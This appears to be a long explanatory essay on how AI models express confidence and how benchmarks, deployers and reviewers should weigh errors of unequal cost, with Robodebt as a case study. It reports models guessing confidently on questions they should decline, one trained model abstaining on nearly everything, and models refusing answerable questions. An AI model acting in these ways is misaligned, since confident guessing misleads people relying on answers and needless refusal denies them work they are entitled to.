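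Training may explain part of the gap. Developers first train a model to predict text, then post-train it to be a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that miscalibration, on one simple measure, should be small after the first stage. That measure is weak, since a model that gave every possible text the same probability would pass it. Scoring that gives no credit for admitting uncertainty then rewards confident guesses. OpenAI's 2023 technical report shows such a change in GPT-4, whose ECE on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards.

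Post-training can also improve calibration if developers aim for it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports on a model trained with rewards for justified confidence and penalties for confident errors. Afterwards, most of its errors came with low confidence, and its reasoning was no less accurate. Poor calibration therefore seems to result at least partly from what developers reward.

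### Confidence in long texts

Most of this evidence comes from short questions with a single answer. A calibrated probability for a whole summary is harder to define. Suppose a summary contains 20 claims, each 95% likely to be true. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the errors always occur together, it is 95%. A caseworker couldn't tell from either figure which claim to check. A separate probability for each claim would show this, but 20 percentages would make the summary tiring to read.

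Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge a text by what readers can do with it. They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance" in longer answers, and rewarded it when a reader could use the text to give calibrated answers to related questions. Its texts were about as accurate as those of models trained only to be factual, and much better calibrated.

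Unlike probabilities attached to individual claims, this approach can also catch omissions, because a reader asked about a disability that the summary left out will probably answer wrongly. But as with the follow-up questions in *Truthful AI*, someone has to know what to ask, which means considering the stakes before the caseworker makes the decision.

### How people read a model's confidence

Even an honestly stated probability is of little use if readers misjudge it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people explanations that language models had written for their answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording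 to match the model's internal confidence, for example by adding that the model was not sure, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The exact phrase matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. Participants still accepted some wrong answers with either kind of phrase.

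These experiments support telling users about uncertainty, but they do not show that users can apply a precise threshold. The caseworker who relies on claims above 98.5% has to treat 98% and 99% differently, and "I'm not sure" is too vague to distinguish them.

Hu and Wu point out that someone who sees enough forecasts and outcomes will notice if "40%" really means 20%. If a model's "99%" really means 90%, a caseworker who checked 50 such claims would find about five errors, instead of the one or none she would usually find if the 99% were accurate. But she has no reason to check claims that appear to be above her threshold, so she may never find out. The agency would have to check a random sample of them for her.

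The agency could also spare the caseworker the arithmetic by having software mark every claim below a set probability. The model would still report the same probabilities to everyone, but the agency, rather than the caseworker, would choose the threshold, and she would see only the marks.

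## What tests show when errors carry different costs

In the benefits agency example, model B was less accurate than model A but did less harm. If this rarely happened with real models, a buyer could rely on a general accuracy score and ignore how much harm each error does. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 help show how often it happens. Some also show whether models become more careful when told the consequences of a mistake.

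### How UtilityBench prices an error

UtilityBench, from Lei and colleagues, has 15,000 questions. Half have a known answer and come from 17 existing tests of subjects such as medicine, law, coding and mathematics. A model should refuse the other half, which come from the AbstentionBench collection, for example because they lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. In one, the model is asked which of four drugs is best for a 51-year-old woman whose hands tremble, but is given no diagnosis.

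Each question has its own error cost. Language models were shown four questions at a time and picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it. Lei and colleagues used a statistical model to turn the choices from 18,750 such groups into a single scale. They set the median cost at 2 because people often weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. A typical error therefore loses twice what a right answer gains. The costs range from 0.07 to 105, with a mean of 5.1. The question about trembling hands has a cost of 14.6, compared with 0.9 for one about the body symmetry of an obscure species.

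The scoring rule is:

- A correct answer earns 1, and so does refusing a question that has no proper answer.
- A wrong answer loses *L*, the cost for that question. Any definite answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong.
- Refusing an answerable question loses *C*, which is 2 in the main test.

The threshold for answering, (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*), is then 81% for a question where the penalty for a wrong answer, *L*, is 14.6, and 97% for the question with the highest penalty. It is zero for the roughly half of questions with a penalty of 2 or less. On those, even a wild guess is at least as good as a refusal, as long as the question is answerable.

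To compute its final utility score, the benchmark ranks a model's responses by confidence, keeps those at the top and replaces the rest with refusals. It averages the results as the number kept rises from none to all, which gives confident mistakes more weight than a simple average under this scoring rule would. It then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

In the main comparison, however, every answer had a confidence of 1 and every refusal a confidence of 0. Before rescaling, the score then works out as

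−0.5 + (1 − *r*/2) × (*U* + 0.5),

where *U* is the average under the scoring rule, *r* is the share of questions the model answered, and −0.5 is what a model would average by refusing everything. The factor 1 − *r*/2 means that a model that answers more often keeps a smaller part of whatever it gains over constant refusal.

### More right answers, lower utility

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models without web search and with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. They told each model to answer only if it had enough information and was confident, but did not tell it the error costs. The table shows six of the results.

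| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions refused | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 86.6% | 0.813 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 0.635 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered more of the answerable questions correctly than any other model but came 14th on utility, just behind the older GPT-5. Gemini 3.6 Flash came first on utility, although nine models had more correct answers.

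Turning on reasoning did not reliably improve utility. When Lei and colleagues did this for four models, all four answered more of the answerable questions correctly but refused fewer of the unanswerable ones. GPT-5.6 Luna at its highest setting went from 61.3% to 76.6% correct, and its utility rose from 0.699 to 0.732. MiMo V2.5 went from 60.5% to 73.7% correct, but its utility fell from 0.748 to 0.691 because it refused only 57.6% of the unanswerable questions, down from 82.1%. The other two models' utility barely changed.

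### How much the unequal costs matter

Most of the effect seems to come from the unanswerable half of the test, so these results may be weaker evidence for weighting errors individually than they look. The published rates are enough to calculate how Sol and GPT-5 did on each half.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct | 60.8% | 75.0% |
| Answerable: wrong | 25.1% | 22.4% |
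| Answerable: refused | 14.1% | 2.7% |
| Unanswerable: refused | 79.6% | 62.4% |
| Unanswerable: answered anyway | 20.4% | 37.6% |

On the answerable half, Sol gave more correct answers, slightly fewer wrong ones and far fewer unnecessary refusals, so it would win that half under any uniform penalty for errors. It lost overall because it answered many questions it should have refused. If proper refusals count as correct, GPT-5 got 70.2% of the whole test right and Sol got 68.7%, so GPT-5 leads on accuracy even without a penalty for errors. The factor for answering often also helps GPT-5, which would stay slightly ahead on utility even if wrong answers carried no penalty.

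The same rates allow a rough test of all 20 models. Recalculating the utility scores with every error given the average weight of 5.1 produces almost the same ranking as using the individual weights, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). The same three Gemini models come first, in the same order. Accuracy on the answerable questions has a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the published utility scores.

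Sol is the main exception. It ranks 19th when all errors cost the same but 14th when each question has its own error cost, which suggests that, compared with other models, it tended to make its errors on questions where errors cost less.

UtilityBench therefore shows that accuracy on answerable questions is a poor guide to which model is more useful, but it provides much weaker evidence that each error needs its own weight. This may be partly because it covers so many subjects. Over thousands of varied questions, a model that makes more errors will usually make more of the serious ones too.

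A buyer with a narrower use could still need to see the individual error penalties. Lei and colleagues found that Sol's readiness to answer helped it in subjects where errors carried a small penalty and hurt it where the penalty was large. Gemini 3.6 Flash sensibly refused to choose a drug for the woman with trembling hands, while Sol picked one. But Gemini also refused to give the standard legal definition of when evidence counts as hearsay.

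The ranking also depends on how heavily unnecessary refusals are penalised. It changed little when Lei and colleagues varied *C* between 0.5 and 4, more from 8, and substantially from 16. Cautious models do best when the penalty is low, and Sol ranks higher as it increases. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused about 23% of the answerable questions, compared with 3% for Sol. An agency whose caseworkers can easily look up whatever the model declines to answer might prefer Gemini, while one with a long backlog might not.

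### A fixed penalty on newer models

AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's benchmark, deducts one point for every wrong answer, whatever the question. Jackson and colleagues asked 36 models 6,000 questions on 42 topics and told them that abstaining was better than answering wrongly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 answered about 49% of the questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, with 36% accuracy, because it answered only about 31% of the questions wrongly. A model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

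The accuracy and index rankings still differed on a later version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. GPT-5.5 ranked first for accuracy, at 57%, but third on the index with 20 points, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro with 33. When GPT-6 Astra later took first place on the index with 44 points, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first for accuracy and was only one point behind on the index. On the newest leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on both, with 79% accuracy and an index score of 67.

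The two measures are likely to agree more often as models improve. A model that is right 39% of the time can lose up to 61 points through wrong answers, so its score depends heavily on how often it guesses instead of abstaining. A model with 79% accuracy can lose at most 21 points. To beat Fable 5.2's score of 67, another model with 75% accuracy would have to be wrong on fewer than 8% of questions.

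This convergence depends on the low penalty. Fable 5.2's two scores imply that it was wrong on about 12% of questions. If the penalty for each error were 3 points instead of 1, it would still score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. If the penalty were 9 points, it would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than a model that never answered. Fable 5.2 might have abstained more if it had been told about the higher penalty. But someone who needs to be 90% sure before acting cannot assume that the top model on this leaderboard is safe to rely on whenever it answers.

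### When one error costs twenty times another

Sharma and colleagues tested systems that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers, including the commercial system Jev and the open Kev family. In one task, the systems had to spot the 257 phishing attacks in a set of 500 emails. A missed attack counted as much as 20 false alarms.

Kev's largest version was right about 74% of the time. Flagging every email would be right only 51% of the time, because 51% of the emails were attacks. But taking Kev's top answer cost 48,800 per 10,000 emails, while flagging everything cost 4,860, about a tenth as much. Kev would be clearly better than flagging everything if a missed attack cost the same as a false alarm, but the unequal costs reverse the ranking.

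Jev's top answer was right for 492 of the 500 emails. All eight errors were missed attacks. If each missed attack counts as much as 20 false alarms, the errors were equivalent to 160 false alarms. Software can also act on Jev's probabilities instead of its top answer. Under this weighting, it should flag any email with more than a 1/21 chance (about 4.8%) of being an attack. Jev was underconfident and gave nearly all the legitimate emails a higher chance than that, so this method flagged 498 emails. It caught every attack but raised 241 false alarms, a worse result than using the top answers.

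The difference between 160 and 241 is too uncertain to show which method is better in general. But a filter that flags almost everything is useless in practice because staff would soon ignore it, and a fixed penalty for each false alarm doesn't account for that.

Acting on probabilities also changed which model was better on another task, assigning each customer support ticket one of five priority levels. The penalty per level was 2 for rating a ticket too low and 1 for rating it too high.

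| System | Cost per 10,000 tickets using the top answer | Cost using the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 4,780 | 7,960 |
| Kev, 4 billion parameters | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Kev, 0.8 billion parameters | 13,580 | 9,860 |

Using the probabilities made the two most accurate systems worse and the two smaller versions of Kev better. The middle version of Kev overtook the largest one, although it got fewer priorities right. So even an agency that knows exactly how serious each error is still has to test the model the way it plans to use it.

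These tests suggest that rankings often change when wrong answers are penalized more than abstentions, but that a single penalty can capture much of the change on a broad test. Separate penalties matter more when a system makes one kind of decision and one error is much worse than the other. Someone choosing a general assistant could reasonably use a score with one penalty, but that would be a poor way to choose a phishing filter or a model for deciding benefit claims.

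### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can adjust to the penalty for an error only if it is given that penalty or can infer it. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule in the question. They tried this on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. They expressed each penalty as an equivalent credit for abstaining. For example, a penalty of 3 is equivalent to 75% credit for "I don't know".

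They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first, and otherwise it abstains. When errors carried no penalty and the question said so, the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The table gives average scores per question, with a penalty of 1 in the last three columns.

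| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Gemini ranked first throughout, but the order of the other models changed. Claude ranked last on accuracy, narrowly second when errors were penalized, and last again when the questions stated the scoring rule.

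Stating the rule improved all four models' scores at a penalty of 1, and, with one exception, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But they did not adjust enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by always answering "I don't know."

Models can also adjust in the other direction. GPT-5-mini left most questions blank in the ordinary test but abstained on only 1.5% when told that errors carried no penalty. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, which put it ahead of o4-mini.

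The proposal is mainly meant to change what developers have a reason to build. In the ordinary test, the consistency check lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the questions stated the rule, the check raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) distinguishes abstaining more often from abstaining at the right threshold, and tests open models on similar rules in several wordings. It also corrects an error in the 2025 version of the proposal, which paired a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2. The penalty should have been 3. A penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above 67% confidence, so a model could not have followed both parts of the instruction.

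### Training models to respond to costs

A developer could build the penalty into training instead of stating it in the question. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports doing this with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on school mathematics problems. The model scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, it was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so at a penalty of 0.70/0.30, about 2.3, answering everything would score the same on average as always saying "I don't know".

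With penalties below that level, the model kept answering. When the penalty was four times as high, about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99% of the problems in both training runs, including every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training. With a penalty of 9.4, a model should answer when its chance of being correct is above 90%, so it should have kept answering most of those. The model seems to have learned to abstain regardless of the question instead of learning to tell safe questions from risky ones. This result comes from one small model, and larger ones may learn the difference more easily.

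Training with a single penalty also suits a model to only one level of stakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instead gives the model a required confidence level with each question. When that level is 85%, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 85%. The paper notes that such a rule encourages the model to abstain when it is unsure, but does not ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

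Yamin and colleagues separate these two problems. They ask a model for the probability of an event, then state the cost of each kind of mistake and ask it to choose an action. In one case, a student has passed none of their courses, and the model has to decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

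The tests combined 200 such cases, built from 20 datasets, with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing the choice, for example as insurance or a bet. They covered six small models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had just given. When the models worked through the calculation first, that share fell to 5–8% for three of the six.

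Training on worked calculations reduced this to under 2% for those three models when the choice was described in a familiar way. The improvement carried over well to new subjects but less well to new kinds of description. When Yamin and colleagues left one class of descriptions out of the training, two of those three models and one of the other three did worse on that class than the untrained versions had done by working through the calculation. The models may therefore have learned partly how to handle certain kinds of wording. Larger commercial models are probably more consistent, since Yamin and colleagues cite earlier work that found leading models imperfect but fairly coherent.

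The tests also included descriptions that leave out a cost, where the right response is to give the probability, name the missing cost and decline to choose. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11–43% of cases. After training, they did so in 85–99.7%. This may be the most useful result for an agency, because it can supply a missing cost if the model flags it. Otherwise, the model's choice may rest on a guess.

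Outside tests, the consequences of an error usually go unstated, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they need a model to be. Lei and colleagues asked four models to assess these consequences for themselves before deciding whether to answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.749, slightly better than the 0.727 it scored when simply told to answer only if confident. The other three did worse than with that simple instruction. Qwen3.7 Plus scored 0.666, almost the same as the 0.663 it scored with no extra instruction.

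## Whether the stakes can be known in advance, and who sets them

The tests that weight some errors more than others all require someone to say what the output is for and how bad each error would be. This is hardest for the provider of a general-purpose chatbot, who seldom learns how people use its answers.

### What a provider can't see

Kalai and colleagues called penalties based on real harm impractical. They would accept an arbitrary or even random threshold as long as the question states it. Otherwise, they doubt developers would agree on the right penalties. Stating a threshold makes the test fair without requiring anyone to estimate harm, but it does not settle which threshold a hospital or benefits agency should use.

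Sometimes a provider can't tell whether an answer is wrong. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones.

A rough idea of the stakes is often enough, though. Suppose a provider sets the penalty *L* at 9 when the true figure is 18. Its model will answer when it is at least 90% sure, but it should answer only when it is at least about 95% sure. The mistake only matters for answers between those two levels, and the model loses at most 0.9 points on each, on average. If the true figure is 900, the model could lose an average of 89 points on an answer it was 90% sure of. The provider therefore needs to get *L* right to within a small multiple, which is easier than measuring the harm exactly but still impossible if it knows nothing about how the answers will be used.

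### Ranking errors once the use is fixed

Lei and colleagues tested whether people agree with the language models that ranked the errors in UtilityBench. They took 1,500 of its questions, half of them answerable, and arranged them in 1,500 overlapping groups of four. Three people judged each group the way the models had. The judges were 25 master's and doctoral students, who each judged about 180 groups on average. Lei and colleagues combined the choices into one ranking, which had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking.

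If the scores behind the two rankings roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.71 means the rankings agree about 76% of the time on which of two random questions is worse to get wrong, compared with 50% by chance.

People and models agree to some extent even among questions from the same source, so their correlation of 0.71 doesn't come only from both putting medicine above trivia. Lei and colleagues tested this by shuffling the models' scores among questions from the same source, which keeps the differences between sources but removes any agreement within them. None of 9,999 shuffles produced a correlation as high as 0.71, although this test doesn't show how much people and models agree within a source. The correlation also rose as Lei and colleagues included more judgements from either people or models, so part of the disagreement is probably noise from individual judges.

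The result is weaker evidence on foreseeability than it may seem, because all the judges were told to imagine the same situation, in which an ordinary adult relies on a wrong answer. That instruction gave them much of the information a provider lacks. The experiment suggests that people can rank errors once the user has been described to them, but it doesn't test whether anyone can predict who the user will be. Lei and colleagues note that the harm depends on what the user knows, what else the user could do, and whether anyone corrects the error in time.

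A correlation between rankings also doesn't show how large the costs are. Lei and colleagues chose the median cost of 2 themselves, and nobody measured any actual harm. If students and models both underestimate the harm from a missed benefit payment, their estimates will agree but be wrong.

### A year's income and a fortnight's benefit

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019 and used mostly accurate data to make a decision the data did not fit. It relied on simple automated arithmetic, not a language model, but the same mismatch could occur with any system whose output is used for one decision and then reused for another.

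Several benefits for students and unemployed people depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office had figures from employers for longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, divided each figure evenly among the fortnights and compared this average with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person did not disprove it, the department demanded money back.

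In an invented example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. A student earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then stops working and claims the benefit while studying for the other 13. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$500 for each.

The tax office has correctly recorded her income for the year as A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. With that income she would have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight (500 − 0.5 × 900). The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,435.

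The same arithmetic can miss a real overpayment. If someone on the benefit all year hid A$2,600 earned in a single fortnight, the average would be A$100 a fortnight. The system would find no debt, although the department had paid A$500 too much.

Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to concede in 2019 that her debt was unlawful, was in much the same position as the student. She had worked full-time for the first half of the financial year and claimed a student benefit only in the second. In its order, the court found no evidence for the assumption that she had earned her income evenly, The Canberra Times reported.

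Few recipients had steady earnings. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the public inquiry into the scheme and summarised the results on the blog Austaxpolicy. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, as did at most 10% of those on any other benefit he studied. Most of the rest had fortnights when their income was more than A$200 above or below their average.

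A yearly total is the right figure for some other payments. For Family Tax Benefit, the government compares a family's estimated income with its actual income for the whole year, as Services Australia's *Balancing your family assistance payments* (2026) explains. A test of whether the tax office's totals were correct would have given the same result for both payments.

A supporter of a uniform standard could fairly reply that the demands were false, whatever the stakes. The student had not earned A$1,000 in any fortnight when she was studying, and she did not owe A$5,850, so the letter would have broken a rule against false statements. But someone testing the data before the department sent any letters would have needed to know which claim the data would be used to support.

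### The scale, and what officials knew

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the judgment that approved the first class action settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021). The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors.

The judgment rejected averaging only in some cases. A debt was invalid if the department relied on averaged tax data alone, with no evidence that the person earned a steady income and no other support for its assumption. About 202,000 other members of the class action had debts that the department had worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar records, and the judge thought their claims were weak. The department could therefore use tax data to start an investigation, but it needed further evidence to prove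 a debt.

The government promised to withdraw the invalid debts and refund the money. In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement that included A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

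The public inquiry, a Royal Commission, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). It described families who received demands at Christmas, people who first heard of a debt from a debt collector, and a report of a young man's suicide. Nobody had consulted outside groups with an interest in welfare about how the scheme would affect people.

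Some people confirmed the figure that led to their debt. The first letter asked them to check their employer's name and the amount earned, and many agreed because the total for the year was right. The department did not warn them that it would then average that total.

Officials had foreseen the problem. In late 2014, lawyers at the department responsible for social security policy advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. Separate policy advice said that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

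In 2021 Justice Murphy had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

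In the Robodebt case, the department knew exactly which decision it was making and had written advice about what could go wrong, so the case is poor evidence that nobody can know the stakes in advance. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot knows much less, but Robodebt suggests that organisations making consequential decisions can often find out what they need to know if they want to.

### Whose loss counts

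The seriousness of an error also depends on whose losses the calculation includes. When an agency wrongly refuses a benefit, the claimant goes without money she needs. When it wrongly pays one, the agency, and therefore the taxpayer, bears most of the loss, although the claimant may suffer if the agency asks for the money back after she has spent it.

Suppose wrongly paying a claim costs the agency A$5,000. Wrongly refusing one costs the agency A$500 in complaints and appeals, and the claimant A$14,500 through the lost payment, unpaid rent and expensive loans. If the agency counts only its own losses, it should pay a claim when the chance that the claimant qualifies is above 5,000/(5,000 + 500), or about 91%. If it also counts the claimant's losses, the threshold is 5,000/(5,000 + 15,000), or 25%. The two thresholds lead to opposite decisions for every claimant whose chance of qualifying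 is between 25% and 91%, however well calibrated the model is.

An agency judged by its savings might count a wrongful refusal as a gain. Robodebt had this problem, because money recovered from people who owed nothing would look like a saving until somebody overturned the debt.

The scheme also made checking cheaper for the department by shifting the work to recipients. Previously, staff looked through the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for periods five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

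The choice of threshold also determines which group bears the errors. An agency might suspect 1,000 people of having been overpaid, and be right about 95% of the 800 with steady jobs but only 40% of the 200 casual workers. If it demands money from everyone, it wrongly pursues 40 people with steady jobs and 120 casual workers. If it demands money only when it is more than 50% sure, it pursues none of the casual workers. This avoids the 120 wrong demands, but taxpayers lose 80 genuine overpayments, and the 40 people with steady jobs are still wrongly pursued. The first policy's overall accuracy score of 84% would not show that casual workers, a fifth of the group, received three quarters of the wrong demands.

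### Who should set the price

The deployer usually knows most about the decision, but it often saves money by undervaluing other people's losses. The people affected know best what a missed payment does to them, but they have little reason to count the cost of wrongful payments. A provider knows how its model tends to fail but little about the decision. None of them has much reason to count the cumulative harm that small errors do to shared knowledge.

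Legislators have sometimes already settled part of the question. The Royal Commission pointed out that Australian law tied benefits to fortnightly income so that people would get help when they needed it. The department had no authority to decide that a yearly average was close enough.

Where the law doesn't set how heavily an error should count, it seems best for the affected people to help estimate the losses and for someone other than the deployer to approve the result. The method used for UtilityBench could help with the estimates. An agency could list 60 kinds of error in its summaries and show them, four at a time, to claimants and caseworkers. With as many judgements per item as in the student experiment, this would take 180 judgements, about as many as one student made. The agency would want several people from each group, but the work would still be modest.

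If claimants and caseworkers produce different rankings, the agency should publish both. The difference may not affect the choice of model. In the earlier example, model B was better than model A as long as a lost payment was worse than three and a half misspelt street names, and both groups would probably agree that it is.

### Disclaimers and new uses

Providers who don't know how people will use their outputs often add a notice such as "not for reliance". The notice may move the loss from the provider to the user, but it reduces the total only if people behave differently. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong and relying on a wrong one costs A$1,000, so the average loss is A$20 per answer. If the notice persuades one user in ten to check, the average loss is still A$18, plus the cost of checking.

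A specific warning can do more than a general one. If each tax figure had carried a note saying that it was a total for the period and did not show income in any particular fortnight, staff could have seen which decision the figure could not support on its own.

Robodebt's defenders relied on something like a disclaimer. When the Ombudsman asked about the 2014 legal advice, officials said that the department had since given recipients a chance to correct the figures. The Royal Commission found that this chance had always been part of the plan. It was also a weak safeguard, since only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots and some letters went to old addresses. By late January 2017, 76% of the people subject to the online system had debts based on averaging.

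A system can also become unsafe because its use changes, even if the software and data stay the same. Before Robodebt, staff manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year that didn't match tax data, chosen as the most likely to involve large overpayments. If a review costs A$200 and recovers A$2,000 when there has been an overpayment, a 10% chance of one is enough to justify it. Sending a demand without a review needs much stronger evidence. If a wrong demand does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the agency should be more than 80% sure that there was an overpayment.

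An approval should cover a particular context of use and lapse when the output is used for another purpose. The law on negligent statements has a similar limit. In *Caparo*, the auditors were not liable to a bidder who used the accounts for a purpose other than the one they were prepared for. But that rule protects the person who made the statement. To protect the people a decision affects, whoever adopts the new use needs to take responsibility for it.

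Seeking a new approval for every small change would be slow. A reasonable compromise would be to require one whenever a deployer removes a check or lets the output trigger a payment, refusal or demand by itself. For example, a deployer would need approval before caseworkers who had been comparing a summary with the file could read only the summary.

### Ways to supply the missing price

Testers can publish results for many penalties instead of choosing one. Lei and colleagues recalculated their scores for refusal penalties from 0 to 64 using the same responses, which takes almost no extra testing. Kalai and colleagues' tests need a new run for each threshold, but they also show whether a model adjusts when it is told the rule. Buyers can then look up the results closest to their own stakes. This would clearly improve on a single accuracy score, but it would not have exposed Robodebt, because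 no weighting of errors in the yearly totals would have shown that the department needed fortnightly figures.

A fixed list of high-stakes uses doesn't require anyone to estimate the harm from individual errors. Decisions about public benefits are on the EU's list, although a simple averaging rule like Robodebt's might not count as AI. A list ensures that somebody examines the system, which Robodebt badly needed, but it doesn't specify what to look for, and it omits any serious use that legislators did not think of.

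Duties on the deployer address the problem most directly, because the deployer chooses which decision the output informs. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the assumptions and data behind such schemes, consult advocacy groups and frontline staff, and give people a clear way to challenge automated decisions. It also recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms they use, and that the government consider a body that could audit them. Outside scrutiny seems essential, because the department already had most of the relevant information and concealed some of it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

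Asking the user is the easiest remedy and the only one that works for a chatbot with no fixed purpose. A model could ask what an answer is for whenever the user's reply would change what it says or how sure it needs to be. That would clear up the question about phones and help someone who is deciding whether to take a medicine herself. Asking works less well when the user is deciding about somebody else. A caseworker in a hurry may say that a quick summary will do, but the claimant will lose the payment if the summary is wrong, so the agency should set the threshold before the caseworker asks.

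## Whether human reviewers catch the errors that matter

Many organisations treat AI output as a draft that a caseworker, doctor or lawyer checks before anyone acts on it. On this view, the standard of truthfulness should apply to the whole process, so a less accurate model is acceptable if people catch its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

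*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that safety tests should measure how often people and AI together detect a problem, and how much their errors overlap. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 5% of valid benefit claims, and a caseworker working alone would wrongly reject 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly reject the same claim in 0.5% of valid cases, but if the caseworker always defers to the model, that rises to 5%. According to the paper, their errors are likely to overlap less when the AI checks the person's work than when the person relies on the AI's.

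Accuracy scores can be a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's.

### Errors that remain after review

If a model makes errors in a share *e* of its outputs and reviewers catch a share *d* of them, the residual error is

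*e* × (1 − *d*).

If a model has a 5% error rate and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, 1% of outputs are still wrong after review. If a better model has a 1% error rate but reviewers catch only 20% of its errors, 0.8% are still wrong. The second model makes one-fifth as many errors, but the number left after review falls by only 20%.

It could not have been worse, though, because the second model would leave only 1.0% wrong even with no review. A smaller improvement in accuracy could leave more errors than before if users check the better model less often, as in the earlier example.

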